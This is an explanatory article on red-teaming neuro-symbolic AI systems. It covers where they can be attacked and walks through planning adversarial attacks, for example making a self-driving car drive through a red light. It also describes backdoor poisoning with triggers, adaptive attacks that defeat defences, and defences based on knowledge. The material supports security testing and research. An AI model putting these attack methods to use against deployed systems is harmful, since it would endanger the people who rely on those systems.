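# Red-Teaming Neuro-Symbolic AI Systems: How They Are Attacked and What the Attacks Show

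## How neuro-symbolic systems work and where they can be attacked

A neuro-symbolic system is an AI system in which neural networks and an explicit reasoning component jointly produce the output. The networks learn from examples to process material that is hard to describe in rules, such as images, sound and free text. The reasoning component works on symbols, using rules that a person can read. It may be a logic program, a database of facts, a planner or a mathematical solver. Researchers have built such systems to choose actions for self-driving cars, design proteins, detect network intrusions and prove theorems.

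Advocates expect these systems to learn from less data than a neural network alone and to be easier to inspect. Many also expect them to be harder to fool, because rules limit the outputs a system can give. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* that researchers often take this robustness for granted, and that the studies reporting it mostly used noisy or unfamiliar data. Unlike random noise, an attacker can search for a system's weak points.

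Researchers disagree about how much the term "neuro-symbolic" covers. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) surveys 103 publications and sets out the range of definitions. The strictest requires the reasoning to be differentiable from end to end, meaning that a training signal can travel back from the final answer, through the rules and into the network. The broadest also includes a language model that calls a proof checker. Only 22 of the publications described deeply integrated systems that meet the strict definition. Another 55 described separate neural and symbolic parts that exchange information, and the remaining 26 covered purely neural or statistical systems, which the survey kept for comparison. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) allows the symbolic component to be any computer program. The broad definition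 is the useful one for security because a loosely coupled system has the same kinds of parts to attack as a tightly coupled one, and usually more code between those parts.

### One digit and one known number

A small task used by Corallo and colleagues shows how a neuro-symbolic system works. A neural network receives an image x of a handwritten digit z, and a symbolic program adds a known number c to that digit. The images come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits long used to test neural networks. The program consists of a single rule, y = z + c, where y is the answer.

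The digit z is a concept, a symbol with an intended meaning that the network passes to the reasoning part. The number c reaches the program by another route. Corallo and colleagues assume the attacker cannot alter it, which makes it clean context.

The network does not hand over a single digit. It assigns a probability to each of the ten possibilities, written p(z | x), and these add up to 1. The system then computes the probability of each answer as follows:

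P(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[the program derives y from z and c]

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the program derives y from that digit and that known number, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of whichever of the ten digits lead to y.

Suppose the image shows a slightly carelessly written 5 and c is 8. The network assigns probability 0.90 to the digit 5, 0.07 to 3, 0.03 to 6 and 0 to the rest. Only 5 plus 8 makes 13, so P(13) = 0.90. Likewise, P(11) = 0.07 and P(14) = 0.03, and the system outputs 13. An answer such as 40 gets probability 0 whatever the image looks like, because no digit plus 8 makes 40.

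### Ways of joining the network to the rules

One family of designs uses the rules only during training. The network learns to produce the final answer itself, and the training procedure adds a penalty whenever its outputs break a rule. Semantic loss, a well-known version, sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. For the digit task, suppose the network has two sets of outputs, one for the digit and one for the sum. The digit probabilities are those above, and the network gives 0.80 to the sum 13, 0.10 to 11 and 0.10 to 14. If we treat the two sets as independent, the probability that they agree with y = z + 8 is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.73, and the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. Logic Tensor Networks do something similar with fuzzy logic, in which a statement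 can be partly true. Each rule is satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1, which training can increase.

After training, a system of this kind does not have to check the rule again. The network could label a new image as a 7 and still output 13. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it, because a penalty allows trade-offs and does not guarantee compliance on future inputs. Such systems are a borderline case under the definition at the start of this section, since they no longer reason explicitly once they are in use.

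DeepProbLog keeps the rules in place. It extends ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, so that neural networks can supply some of the probabilities. To answer a query, it finds the rules and facts that apply, runs the network, and compiles the result into an arithmetic circuit that evaluates the formula above. Because every step of that circuit is differentiable, the network can learn from final answers alone. For example, if a trainer supplies the image, c = 8 and the answer 13 without labelling the digit, training raises p(5 | x) because only the digit 5 yields 13. When several combinations of concepts yield the same answer, the answer doesn't determine which combination is correct, and the network may learn concepts that do not have their intended meanings. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

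The sum over ten digits takes almost no computation. Corallo and colleagues also tested a driving task with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether an obstacle is present, where the formula covers 2²¹ combinations, a little over two million. Scallop, a system built on the database language Datalog, limits the computation by keeping only the k most likely derivations of each answer.

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method by adding two handwritten digits between 0 and 2. Suppose the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the second image 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Three derivations lead to the sum 2: 0 + 2 with probability 0.03, 1 + 1 with 0.35, and 2 + 0 with 0.04, for an exact total of 0.42. With k = 1, Scallop would keep only 1 + 1 and use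 0.35 as the probability of the sum.

In the third design, a language model calls the reasoning component as a tool. A user uploads the picture and asks for the number in it plus eight. The model writes a line of code, `print(5 + 8)`, and an interpreter returns 13. In more demanding versions, the model translates a problem into logic for a solver, or writes a proof for a checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Translating ordinary language into logic or code is called formalisation, and the solver's guarantee does not cover it. If the model had written `print(7 + 8)`, the interpreter would have run it just as correctly and returned 15. The model also tends to commit to one reading of the picture, so the small probabilities on 3 and 6, which DeepProbLog carries through to the answer, are lost before the reasoning starts.

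### Following the data

The input is the most exposed point. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained system during use to cause an error. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of altered stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs. In the digit task, an attacker alters the pixels of the 5 until the network classifies it as a 7 with 0.90 confidence. The program then applies its addition rule correctly, adding 8 to get 15, and the system outputs this wrong answer with the same confidence it had in the right one.

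An attacker can fool a network trained with a penalty by disturbing its output for the sum, whether or not the digit changes too. To fool DeepProbLog, the attacker has to change the concept to one from which the rules derive the desired answer. But differentiability helps the attacker, because the same calculation that shows how to adjust the weights to make 13 more likely can also show how to adjust the pixels to make it less likely.

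Attackers can also act earlier, through the training data. Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the stored knowledge a system relies on. NIST uses the word only for attacks during training, but studies of systems that look up facts also use it for corrupting those facts. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an image, the trigger may be a small patch in one corner, a faint warping of the whole picture or a blended-in reflection.

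To plant a backdoor in the digit system, an attacker adds the patch to some training images and raises their answers by one. The attacker doesn't need to change the program or label any digits. The picture of the 5 with c = 8 now has the answer 14. Since the rule has not changed, the network can fit that example only by learning to classify a 5 with a patch as a 6, and the same is true for every value of c. After training, with c = 8, the system answers 13 for a clean picture of a 5 and 14 for one with the patch, so a tester who uses only clean pictures finds nothing wrong.

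The concepts are a third point of access. In many systems they pass between modules as ordinary data, so an intruder who can write to that channel can change a "5" to a "7" without altering the image. Some training schemes also have people label concepts directly. Corallo and colleagues call an attacker who can falsify both these labels and the final answers a stronger threat, because the false concepts and answers could agree with each other and satisfy every rule. They did not test such an attacker. Marra and colleagues list letting operators correct concepts by hand among the ways to keep meanings aligned, but the screen used for this would give an intruder another way in.

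An attacker can also target the stored facts and rules. If y = z + c is changed to y = z + c + 1, every answer is wrong even though the network classifies every digit correctly, so testing the network's accuracy would not reveal the change. Changing c from 8 to 9 makes the answer to one query wrong. Larger systems often keep their facts in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the named relations between them, and many people or automatic processes may add to it. Some systems also learn their rules from the graph. Chiatti and colleagues describe one, AnyBURL, which applies the rules it learns to infer new relations. An attacker who could insert enough false links might therefore also influence which rules it learns.

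An attacker could also target the solver, the engine that carries out the inference. A flaw in its code might make it accept an invalid conclusion. An attacker might also be able to overload it with a calculation that is too large. Marra and colleagues note that exact probabilistic reasoning of this kind belongs to a class of counting problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. NIST lists attacks on energy use and response time among the ways to make a system unavailable, and an input that triggers an enormous calculation would be one such attack. Neither Corallo and colleagues nor Richards and colleagues tampered with the solver in their experiments, so this remains a theoretical possibility.

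The last target is the code that joins the parts. In the digit system, a table records that the network's sixth output stands for the digit 5. If an attacker shifts that table by one place, the system misreads every digit, even though the network and the program are intact. DeepProbLog needs little of this code, but a language model with tools needs a lot to select the tool, pass on the query and interpret the result. Chiatti and colleagues call both the choice of tool and the use of its results brittle, and warn that an early mistake can cascade through the later steps. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That suits a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but anyone testing a complete neuro-symbolic system has to cover attacks on both the model and the platform, since a wrong symbol does the same harm whether it came from a doctored image or an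 altered table.

According to Corallo and colleagues, Manoj Parmar's *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (June 2026) argues that neuro-symbolic systems are not inherently safe and divides their attack surface into five layers: neural perception, symbolic knowledge, reasoning, orchestration and data. Orchestration corresponds roughly to the joining code. The layers are a guide to where one might look for weaknesses, but Corallo and colleagues say the paper includes no experiments on how established systems behave under concrete attacks on their training.

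### Threat models and red teams

No attacker reaches all of these points at once, and a result means little unless the reader knows which ones the attacker could reach. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST classifies attacks similarly, by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes three broad goals: making the system unavailable, making its outputs wrong, and extracting private information.

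Corallo and colleagues assume a dishonest data supplier who can alter a share of the training images and their final answers, 10 per cent in most of the experiments. This attacker knows nothing about the network's design and cannot change the program, the training procedure or c. Richards and colleagues also consider a backdoor attacker, as well as one who acts only after training. This second attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its symbolic part, and can alter the input. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.03, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, and had 100 steps to search for the best change. A system that resists one of these attackers may still be vulnerable to the other.

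Corallo and colleagues assume that the context c stays clean because it may be fixed in advance in practice, and because an attacker who could change it together with the image would face a much easier task, little different from attacking a plain network. Both reasons are sound for an experiment meant to isolate the effect of the rules. In a deployed system, though, the context might be a map, a patient's record or a retrieved document, and someone has to establish whether outsiders can edit it.

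A red team is a group assigned to find failures by acting as an adversary. Most published attacks come from researchers testing one technique under one threat model. A red team instead starts with a particular system and works out which threat models are realistic for it. It may find that altering a shared database is far easier than altering pixels.

Researchers disagree about whether explicit reasoning in real systems mostly stops an attack, passes it on, or gives the attacker another target. All three can happen in the digit task. An attacker who wants the answer 40 cannot get it by altering the image, because the rules do not allow it. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can turn the 5 into a 7, and the program then derives 15. An attacker can also leave the image alone and edit the rule, which a plain neural network does not have. Corallo and colleagues ask whether symbolic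 knowledge makes a system more resistant or only changes how attacks affect it, and in their backdoor experiments the answer depended on which output the attacker wanted.

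## How to design an attack on a system that reasons explicitly

An attacker who can alter only the input can change the system's output only by changing the concepts the network predicts, so it is easier to plan the attack backwards, from the output to the concepts and then to the pixels.

### From the goal back to the pixels

For example, a car's network might take a camera image and output three yes-or-no concepts: a green light, a red light and an obstacle. The symbolic program has two rules. The car stops if there is a red light or an obstacle, and it drives forward if there is a green light and no reason to stop. If neither rule applies, the program issues no command.

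The car is approaching a red light on an empty road. The network assigns probability 0.95 to a red light, 0.02 to a green light and 0.10 to an obstacle. If we treat the three as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.955. The probability of driving forward is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0009, and the remaining 0.0441 is the probability of no command.

The attacker first defines the threat model. Suppose the attacker knows the network and the rules, can change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and cannot change the program. The attacker then chooses a goal, in this case making the car drive through the red light.

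The third step is to find the combinations of concepts from which the rules derive that goal. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations. Six make the car stop, one leads to no command, and only one, a green light with no red light and no obstacle, makes it drive forward. A computer could also check the roughly two million combinations in the driving task of Corallo and colleagues. For a larger rule set, the attacker can use a logic solver to find a suitable combination. If none exists, as when the attacker wants the car to drive forward and stop at the same time, searching for pixels is pointless.

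Fourth, the attacker picks the combination nearest to the network's current output. Driving forward requires two changes, removing the red light and adding a green one. The network's confidence gives a finer measure of distance. The log-odds of a concept, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 0 at even odds and move further from 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Removing the red light requires shifting its log-odds by 2.9, and adding the green light requires a shift of 3.9, for a total of 6.8. This total is only a rough guide, because one change to the image can affect several concepts. Recolouring a single lamp might both remove the red light and add the green one, so a careful attacker tries several combinations.

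The last step is to search for a change to the image that produces the chosen concepts, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD needs a loss, a number that measures how well the attack is doing. The natural choice here is the negative logarithm of the probability of the wanted combination. PGD starts from a random change within the allowed limit and calculates how each pixel affects the loss. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and pulls back any that have gone past the limit. After many repetitions, the attacker runs the whole system on the altered image to see whether the car drives forward. If it doesn't, the attacker tries the next combination.

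### Three kinds of goal

The attacker might instead accept any wrong output, or might want the system to give the right output for a false reason. These goals differ greatly in difficulty, even for the same image and rules.

| Attacker's goal | Nearest false combination | Result | Log-odds to overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong output | No red light | No command | 2.9 |
| A chosen wrong output | Green light, no red light | Drive forward | 6.8 |
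| The right output through false concepts | Red light and an obstacle | Stop | 2.2 |

How strong a system looks can therefore depend on the attacker's goal. A tester who tries only to make the car drive forward may miss the much easier attack that leaves the car without a command.

If an attacker caused a false obstacle when the car was stopping for a red light anyway, the car would stay where it was after the light turned green, and an investigator reading its log would find the wrong reason for the stop. Corallo and colleagues raise a related possibility, that an attacker could exploit reasoning shortcuts to corrupt the system's reasoning while keeping its outputs consistent with the rules.

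Ordinary accuracy tests miss false concepts that lead to the correct output, because they check only the output. Seven of the eight combinations are false for this image, and five of those seven still make the car stop. How much a test can miss depends on the rules. When a program adds a known number to a digit, every false digit gives a wrong sum. When it multiplies the digit by a known 0, the answer is 0 whatever digit the network outputs. To catch such errors, a tester can label the concepts in the test images and count the cases in which the answer is right but a concept is wrong. The tester can also change the rest of the scene so that the false concept affects the answer, for example by turning the light green.

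### How gradients pass through a logic program

PGD needs gradients, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. DeepProbLog can provide them, even though the rules of a logic program either apply or do not, because its arithmetic circuit works with probabilities. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes how the same circuit can compute the gradients.

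Each number in the circuit is stored with its slopes, the rates at which it changes with each concept's probability. When the circuit adds two numbers, it adds their slopes. When it multiplies a by b, the new slope is b times the slope of a plus a times the slope of b, by the product rule. For the command to drive forward, the circuit multiplies 0.02 (green) by 0.05 (no red) by 0.90 (no obstacle). The result is 0.0009, with a slope of 0.045 for the green light, −0.018 for the red light and −0.001 for the obstacle. The green light has the largest slope, so raising its probability is the most effective first move.

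The attacker then uses the network to calculate how much a pixel affects each concept, multiplies each of these effects by that concept's slope, and adds up the results to get the pixel's total effect.

Scallop attaches a tag to every fact and combines the tags as it applies the rules. *Scallop* (2023) describes a simple setting in which a tag is a number between 0 and 1, "and" takes the smallest tag and "or" takes the largest. The command to drive forward would then get min(0.02, 0.05, 0.90) = 0.02, and the slope would be nonzero only for the green light's probability. The red light would start to matter only once that probability passed 0.05.

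Keeping only the k most likely proofs has a similar effect. The program can prove "stop" from the red light, with probability 0.95, or from an obstacle, with probability 0.10. With k = 1 it keeps only the first proof, so the gradients give an attacker who wants to prevent the stop no information about the obstacle. The search might then remove the red light while making an obstacle more likely, and the car would still stop. To avoid this, an attacker can compute the gradients with a larger k than the system uses. Richards and colleagues lowered k after training in several of their systems and found almost no effect on the success of attacks, so the problem may matter little in practice.

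### When the program gives no gradient

Many symbolic programs are ordinary code or solvers that return a single answer, and an attacker can't differentiate them directly. The attacker can instead sample combinations of concepts according to the network's probabilities, run the program on each and note which ones reach the goal. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, treats each success as a reward and makes the rewarded combinations more likely. ISED, a newer method, estimates a gradient from the inputs and outputs of the sampled runs.

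Richards and colleagues note that REINFORCE gives a weaker training signal than methods that differentiate through the reasoning. In the driving example, a random draw makes the car drive forward with probability 0.0009, or about once in 1,100 draws. If the attacker takes 100 draws, there is a 91 per cent chance that none succeeds, which leaves REINFORCE with no reward to learn from.

An attacker who has worked backwards from the goal often does not need a gradient from the program. In the third step, the attacker found that the rules require a green light, no red light and no obstacle. The loss can measure how close the network's output is to exactly that, which depends only on the network. This method requires knowledge of the rules and access to the network. An attacker who can see only the final command has to try changes and keep the ones that seem to help.

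### Hidden gradients that look like robustness

Suppose the car's designers round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the rules. A slight change to a pixel now has no effect on the command unless it pushes a concept across 0.5, so the slope for nearly every pixel is exactly zero. PGD has no direction to follow and stays where it started. The tester attacks a thousand images, the car stops correctly in all of them, and the system gets a perfect score, even though the network is unchanged and just as easy to fool.

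Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in defences for ordinary image classifiers. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hiding gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They distinguish three causes, and each has a counterpart in neuro-symbolic systems. The first is what they call shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because a step is discrete or numerically unstable. Rounding the concepts has this effect, and so can unstable arithmetic in a system that doesn't deliberately round. If the network gives the red light a probability of 0.999999999, common 32-bit arithmetic stores it as 1, and the chance of driving forward becomes exactly 0. Using the network's raw scores, before it converts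 them to probabilities, helps to avoid this. The second cause is randomness. A system that samples its concepts at random has gradients that vary from run to run, and the attacker can average them over many runs. Third, gradients can shrink towards zero or grow out of control over a long chain of calculations, as might happen in a program that applies its rules many times.

Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation to handle discrete steps. The attacker runs the real system forwards to get its true output, but replaces the discrete step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. In the car, the attacker would use the rounded concepts for the forward run and the unrounded probabilities for the gradient. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the search may take more steps, but it usually still finds an attack.

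They also list five warning signs that a test has failed to find attacks that exist:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker with no access to the gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack still fails when it may change the input without limit.
- Random search finds successful changes where gradient search does not.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

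In a system with rules, testers should apply the third and fifth signs only to goals that the rules allow. An attacker with unlimited control of the image should always be able to make an ordinary classifier fail. But the same attacker can never make the car drive forward and stop at the same time, because the rules forbid it, so this failure doesn't show that the attack is faulty.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

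An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must overcome. By 2020 nearly all new defences for image classifiers had been tested against some form of adaptive attack, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around every one. The designers of these defences had often tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without rethinking it for their own.

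Tramèr and colleagues mostly used simpler attacks than the original tests had. They looked for the one or two parts a defence depended on and attacked those. In a neuro-symbolic system, such a part may be a single concept that appears in many rules. They also took a natural image from a different class and altered the input until an inner layer of the network responded to both in the same way. Against the car, an attacker could use a photograph of a green light as the image to match.

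They also require the loss to be consistent, so that a better score always means a stronger attack. An attacker who wants to prevent the car from stopping might minimise the probability of a red light. That loss is inconsistent, because a change that removes the red light but creates a false obstacle scores well even though the car still stops.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each class a spare copy. The network learns to classify attacked images of a cat as "spare cat", and a fixed rule then converts "spare cat" back to "cat". AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, pushes the image away from "cat", which most easily moves it to "spare cat", so the final answer does not change. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes the image away from both classes at once. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten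 classes, the leading defence of this type kept 58.61 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.52 per cent under the new attack. The defence is not a neuro-symbolic system, but its last step is a rule that maps several network outputs to one answer, and most symbolic programs do that on a larger scale.

Defences continue to fail in this way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences for language models, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent, although most of the original tests had reported rates near zero. For image systems, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences. According to that paper, adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, does hold up in tests, but its drawbacks include lower accuracy on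 normal images and little protection against kinds of attack that the training did not cover.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. That is less certain now that language-model agents have broken some published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of these defences to attack. One agent broke 13 per cent of the real defences and 75 per cent of simplified ones written as exercises, while a stronger model broke 21 per cent of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, and models have improved so much since that the figures are better read as a minimum than as a current estimate.

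### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Small changes to pixels suit an attacker with access to the camera's data. Someone in the street can more easily move a sign or park a van, and can make large changes as long as the scene remains possible and the right answer stays the same. Evaluators for DARPA, the US defence research agency, have also tested systems by varying scenes.

Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, trained an adversary to do this. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of up to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders, with questions such as how large the cube beside the brown object is. The adversary received a description of the scene and the question. It could move each object on a seven-by-seven grid, but not add or remove objects or change the camera. It had access to the attacked model's answers but not to its internal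 workings.

The hard part of such a test is making sure that a changed answer is a mistake. Every CLEVR question comes with a program that computes the correct answer from the scene description. The researchers ran that program on each new arrangement and rejected the scene if the correct answer had changed. A second check rejected scenes with objects outside the usual area, too close together or almost hidden. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one, 0.1 for changing an answer that was already wrong, −0.1 for failing and −0.8 for proposing an invalid scene.

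They trained separate adversaries on random sets of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions, thirty times for each size, against seven models. The table shows percentage accuracy for the sets of 10. The last column shows accuracy when a random generator of valid scenes replaced the trained adversary, with up to 5,000 attempts at each question.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Average under attack | Worst set of ten | Random scenes |
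|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 71.6 |
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 48.0 | 95.8 |
| RN | 93.2 | 80.5 | 47.0 | 92.7 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 48.0 | 96.7 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 69.0 | 99.1 |
| MDetr | 99.7 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 99.7 |
| State-input transformer | 96.8 | 89.3 | 77.0 | 96.5 |

The random scenes did almost no harm, so most of these models would have looked nearly perfect in a test based on random variation. In a small check with people, participants recognised 91 per cent of the cases in which a model had been fooled although the correct answer stayed the same. The attack was much weaker when one adversary had to handle many questions. With sets of 1,000, FiLM's average accuracy fell only to 93.8 per cent and TbD's to 98.0. The large drops therefore show what an attacker can do with a few chosen scenes, not how often the models would fail in general.

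The study is better evidence about how to test explicit reasoning than about explicit reasoning itself. IEP and TbD translate each question into a program, but neural networks carry out the program's steps. The last model in the table received an exact list of the objects and their positions instead of pictures, and it still lost more than seven points. A rule-based program given the same list would have lost nothing, because the researchers used such a program to decide which answers were correct. Against a system that combines a vision network with that program, the adversary could succeed only by arranging objects so that the network misidentified them or misjudged their positions.

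### Measuring success

Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Richards and colleagues use the drop in accuracy divided by accuracy before the attack. Corallo and colleagues count only inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack. If the attacker wants any wrong output, their rate is the share of these inputs that the system misclassifies under attack. If the attacker wants a particular output, they exclude inputs for which that output was already correct and use the share of the rest for which the system gives that output under attack.

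Three measures of the same attack can give different results. Suppose a driving system gives the right command for 900 of 1,000 images, and an attacker tries to make it drive forward in all of them. The attack makes 450 of the 900 right commands wrong. It also makes 30 of the 100 wrong commands right, because driving forward happened to be correct for those images. Accuracy falls from 90 to 48 per cent, so the system loses 42/90, or 47 per cent, of its original accuracy. The share of right commands that became wrong is 450/900, or 50 per cent. Driving forward was already correct in 300 of the 900 images, so the targeted success rate counts only the other 600. If 60 of those changed to driving forward, the rate is 10 per cent.

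The first two measures differ because of the accidental corrections, which matter more when a system is inaccurate before the attack. For example, a system might be right on only 300 of the 1,000 images. If an attack makes 150 of those answers wrong and accidentally corrects 100 others, half of the correct answers have become wrong, but accuracy has dropped only from 30 to 25 per cent, a relative loss of 17 per cent.

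Mouselinos and colleagues reported two further measures, one counting all changed answers and the other counting only changed answers that had been correct. For SAN, the least accurate of their models, these were 23.9 and 14.2 per cent for sets of ten.

A success rate can also make the worse system look better. Suppose an attack cuts one system's accuracy from 95 to 57 per cent and another's from 70 to 49 per cent. The first loses 40 per cent of its accuracy and the second only 30 per cent, but the second makes more mistakes both before and during the attack. Researchers therefore commonly report accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, beside normal accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy is very sensitive to the settings of the attack.

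### Controls for a fair comparison

An experiment that tests whether rules make a system more robust has to change only the rules. The neural and neuro-symbolic versions need the same training data and the same encoder, the part of the network that processes the image, since a larger or better trained encoder could account for any difference in robustness. Corallo and colleagues used the same encoder, data and training settings for both versions and changed only the part that turns the encoder's output into an answer. They repeated each experiment with five random starting points to show how much of a difference could be due to chance.

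The attack budget, including the size of the allowed change and the number of search steps, should match as well, and it must suit the task. Richards and colleagues found that changes of 0.03 per pixel defeated their leaf-recognition models every time, which would have made any comparison meaningless, so they reduced the limit to 0.007. In another task, the neuro-symbolic models ran so slowly that they cut the search to 10 steps for both versions, compared with 100 or 200 elsewhere. A shorter search is more likely to miss attacks. If the rules hide the gradient in one system, the same search is much weaker against that system, even with the same number of steps. Each version should therefore face the best attack that the tester can design for it within the shared limits.

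When an attack fails, the tester should check that it works on a system known to be vulnerable. Corallo and colleagues tried four backdoor methods, one of which had almost no effect on their arithmetic tasks, even against the plain neural network. They then ran it on ordinary digit recognition, where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points between runs. They took this as evidence that their code was correct and set the method aside when discussing the arithmetic results. Because the success rate varied so much, the check shows that the attack can work but not that it works reliably. A tester can therefore infer little from its failure on arithmetic about whether the rules gave any protection.

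## The case that explicit knowledge makes attacks harder

Researchers who expect rules to protect a system argue that the rules tie its concepts together. A stop sign is red and has eight sides, so an attacker who wants a car to mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign must also make it detect a false octagon and a false red surface, with the same change to the image. If either is missing, the system can detect the contradiction and raise an alarm or correct the mistake. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that people with background knowledge are hard to fool in this way. DARPA has built a research programme around a similar hypothesis.

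According to this argument, explicit knowledge offers protection even for outputs that the rules allow, in addition to forbidding others, such as 40 in the digit task. The network itself does not need to become more robust. In the backdoor experiments of Corallo and colleagues, the network still learned the trigger, and the symbolic part provided whatever protection the system had.

### One rule and two detectors

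Let A be "this is a stop sign" and B be "this sign has eight sides". The rule "A implies B" forbids only one combination, a stop sign without eight sides. Suppose one network estimates A and another estimates B from a picture of a round speed limit sign. An attack raises the probability of A to 0.9, but does not affect the second network, which gives B a probability of 0.01. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

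| Combination | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.083 |
| A without B | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0 |
| B without A | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.908 |

The rule removes the second row. The other three rows add up to 0.109, and dividing each by 0.109 makes them add up to 1 again. The probability of a stop sign falls from 0.9 to about 0.08. The system could also use the 0.891 probability of the forbidden combination as an alarm, since the two networks rarely disagree that strongly about a normal picture.

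In effect, the rule multiplies the odds of A by the probability of B. The attacked network gave odds of 9 to 1, and 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08. An attacker could get around the rule in two ways. One is to raise B from 0.01 to 0.12. The octagon detector would still give a low probability of an octagon, but the stop sign would become more likely than not, because 9 × 0.12 is more than 1. The other is to leave B at 0.01 and raise A to 0.999. The odds are then 999 × 0.01, or about 10 to 1, and the system accepts the false stop sign, giving it a probability of 0.91.

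The rule also raises B from 0.01 to 0.09, although the evidence for B has not changed. Teso (2019), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, uses this kind of effect to argue that rules can spread an attack's damage.

A rule of this form protects in only one direction. Suppose an attacker hides a real stop sign by lowering A (stop sign) to 0.1, while the second network correctly gives B (eight sides) 0.99. The rule "A implies B" allows octagons that are not stop signs, so A stays at about 0.1. The designer needs the converse rule, that a sign with eight sides is a stop sign, which raises A to 0.92.

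### A main network with helpers

Gürel and colleagues use both kinds of rule in their Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP), in which a main model identifies the sign and other models detect its features. Permissive models detect features sufficient for an answer, such as an octagon for a stop sign. Preventative models detect necessary features, whose absence counts against the answer. The same feature can be both sufficient and necessary.

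KEMLP does not treat any rule as certain. Each model has a weight, and for a yes-or-no question the system calculates a score:

S = b + w(2s − 1) + Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

Here s is the main model's output (1 for yes, 0 for no), sᵢ are the outputs of the permissive models, sⱼ are those of the preventative models, and b is a constant. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−S)), where S is the score. A permissive model affects the score only when it detects its feature, and a preventative model only when it doesn't.

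Suppose the main model has weight 2, each helper has weight 3 and b is 0. Stickers on a stop sign make the main model output "no", which contributes −2. The permissive model detects the octagon and adds 3, while the preventative model detects nothing that rules out a stop sign and adds nothing. The score is 1, so the system recognises the stop sign with probability 0.73. If the main model had a weight of 4, the attack would have succeeded.

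The weights are learned in training, and because the main model is almost always right on normal images, ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped its answers at random in a chosen share of the training examples, which forced the system to rely on the helpers as well. The share represents how often the designer expects attacks.

### What the theory needs

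The theory concerns accuracy averaged over normal and attacked images, weighted by how common each kind is. A helper's truth rate α is how often it votes when it should, and its false rate ε is how often it votes when it should not. The main assumption is that the models' errors are independent, given the correct answer and whether the image was attacked.

In the simplest case there are n permissive and n preventative models, all with the same α and ε, and attacks do not change these rates. Yes and no are equally common, and the main model is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. The accuracy of the whole system is then at least

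1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

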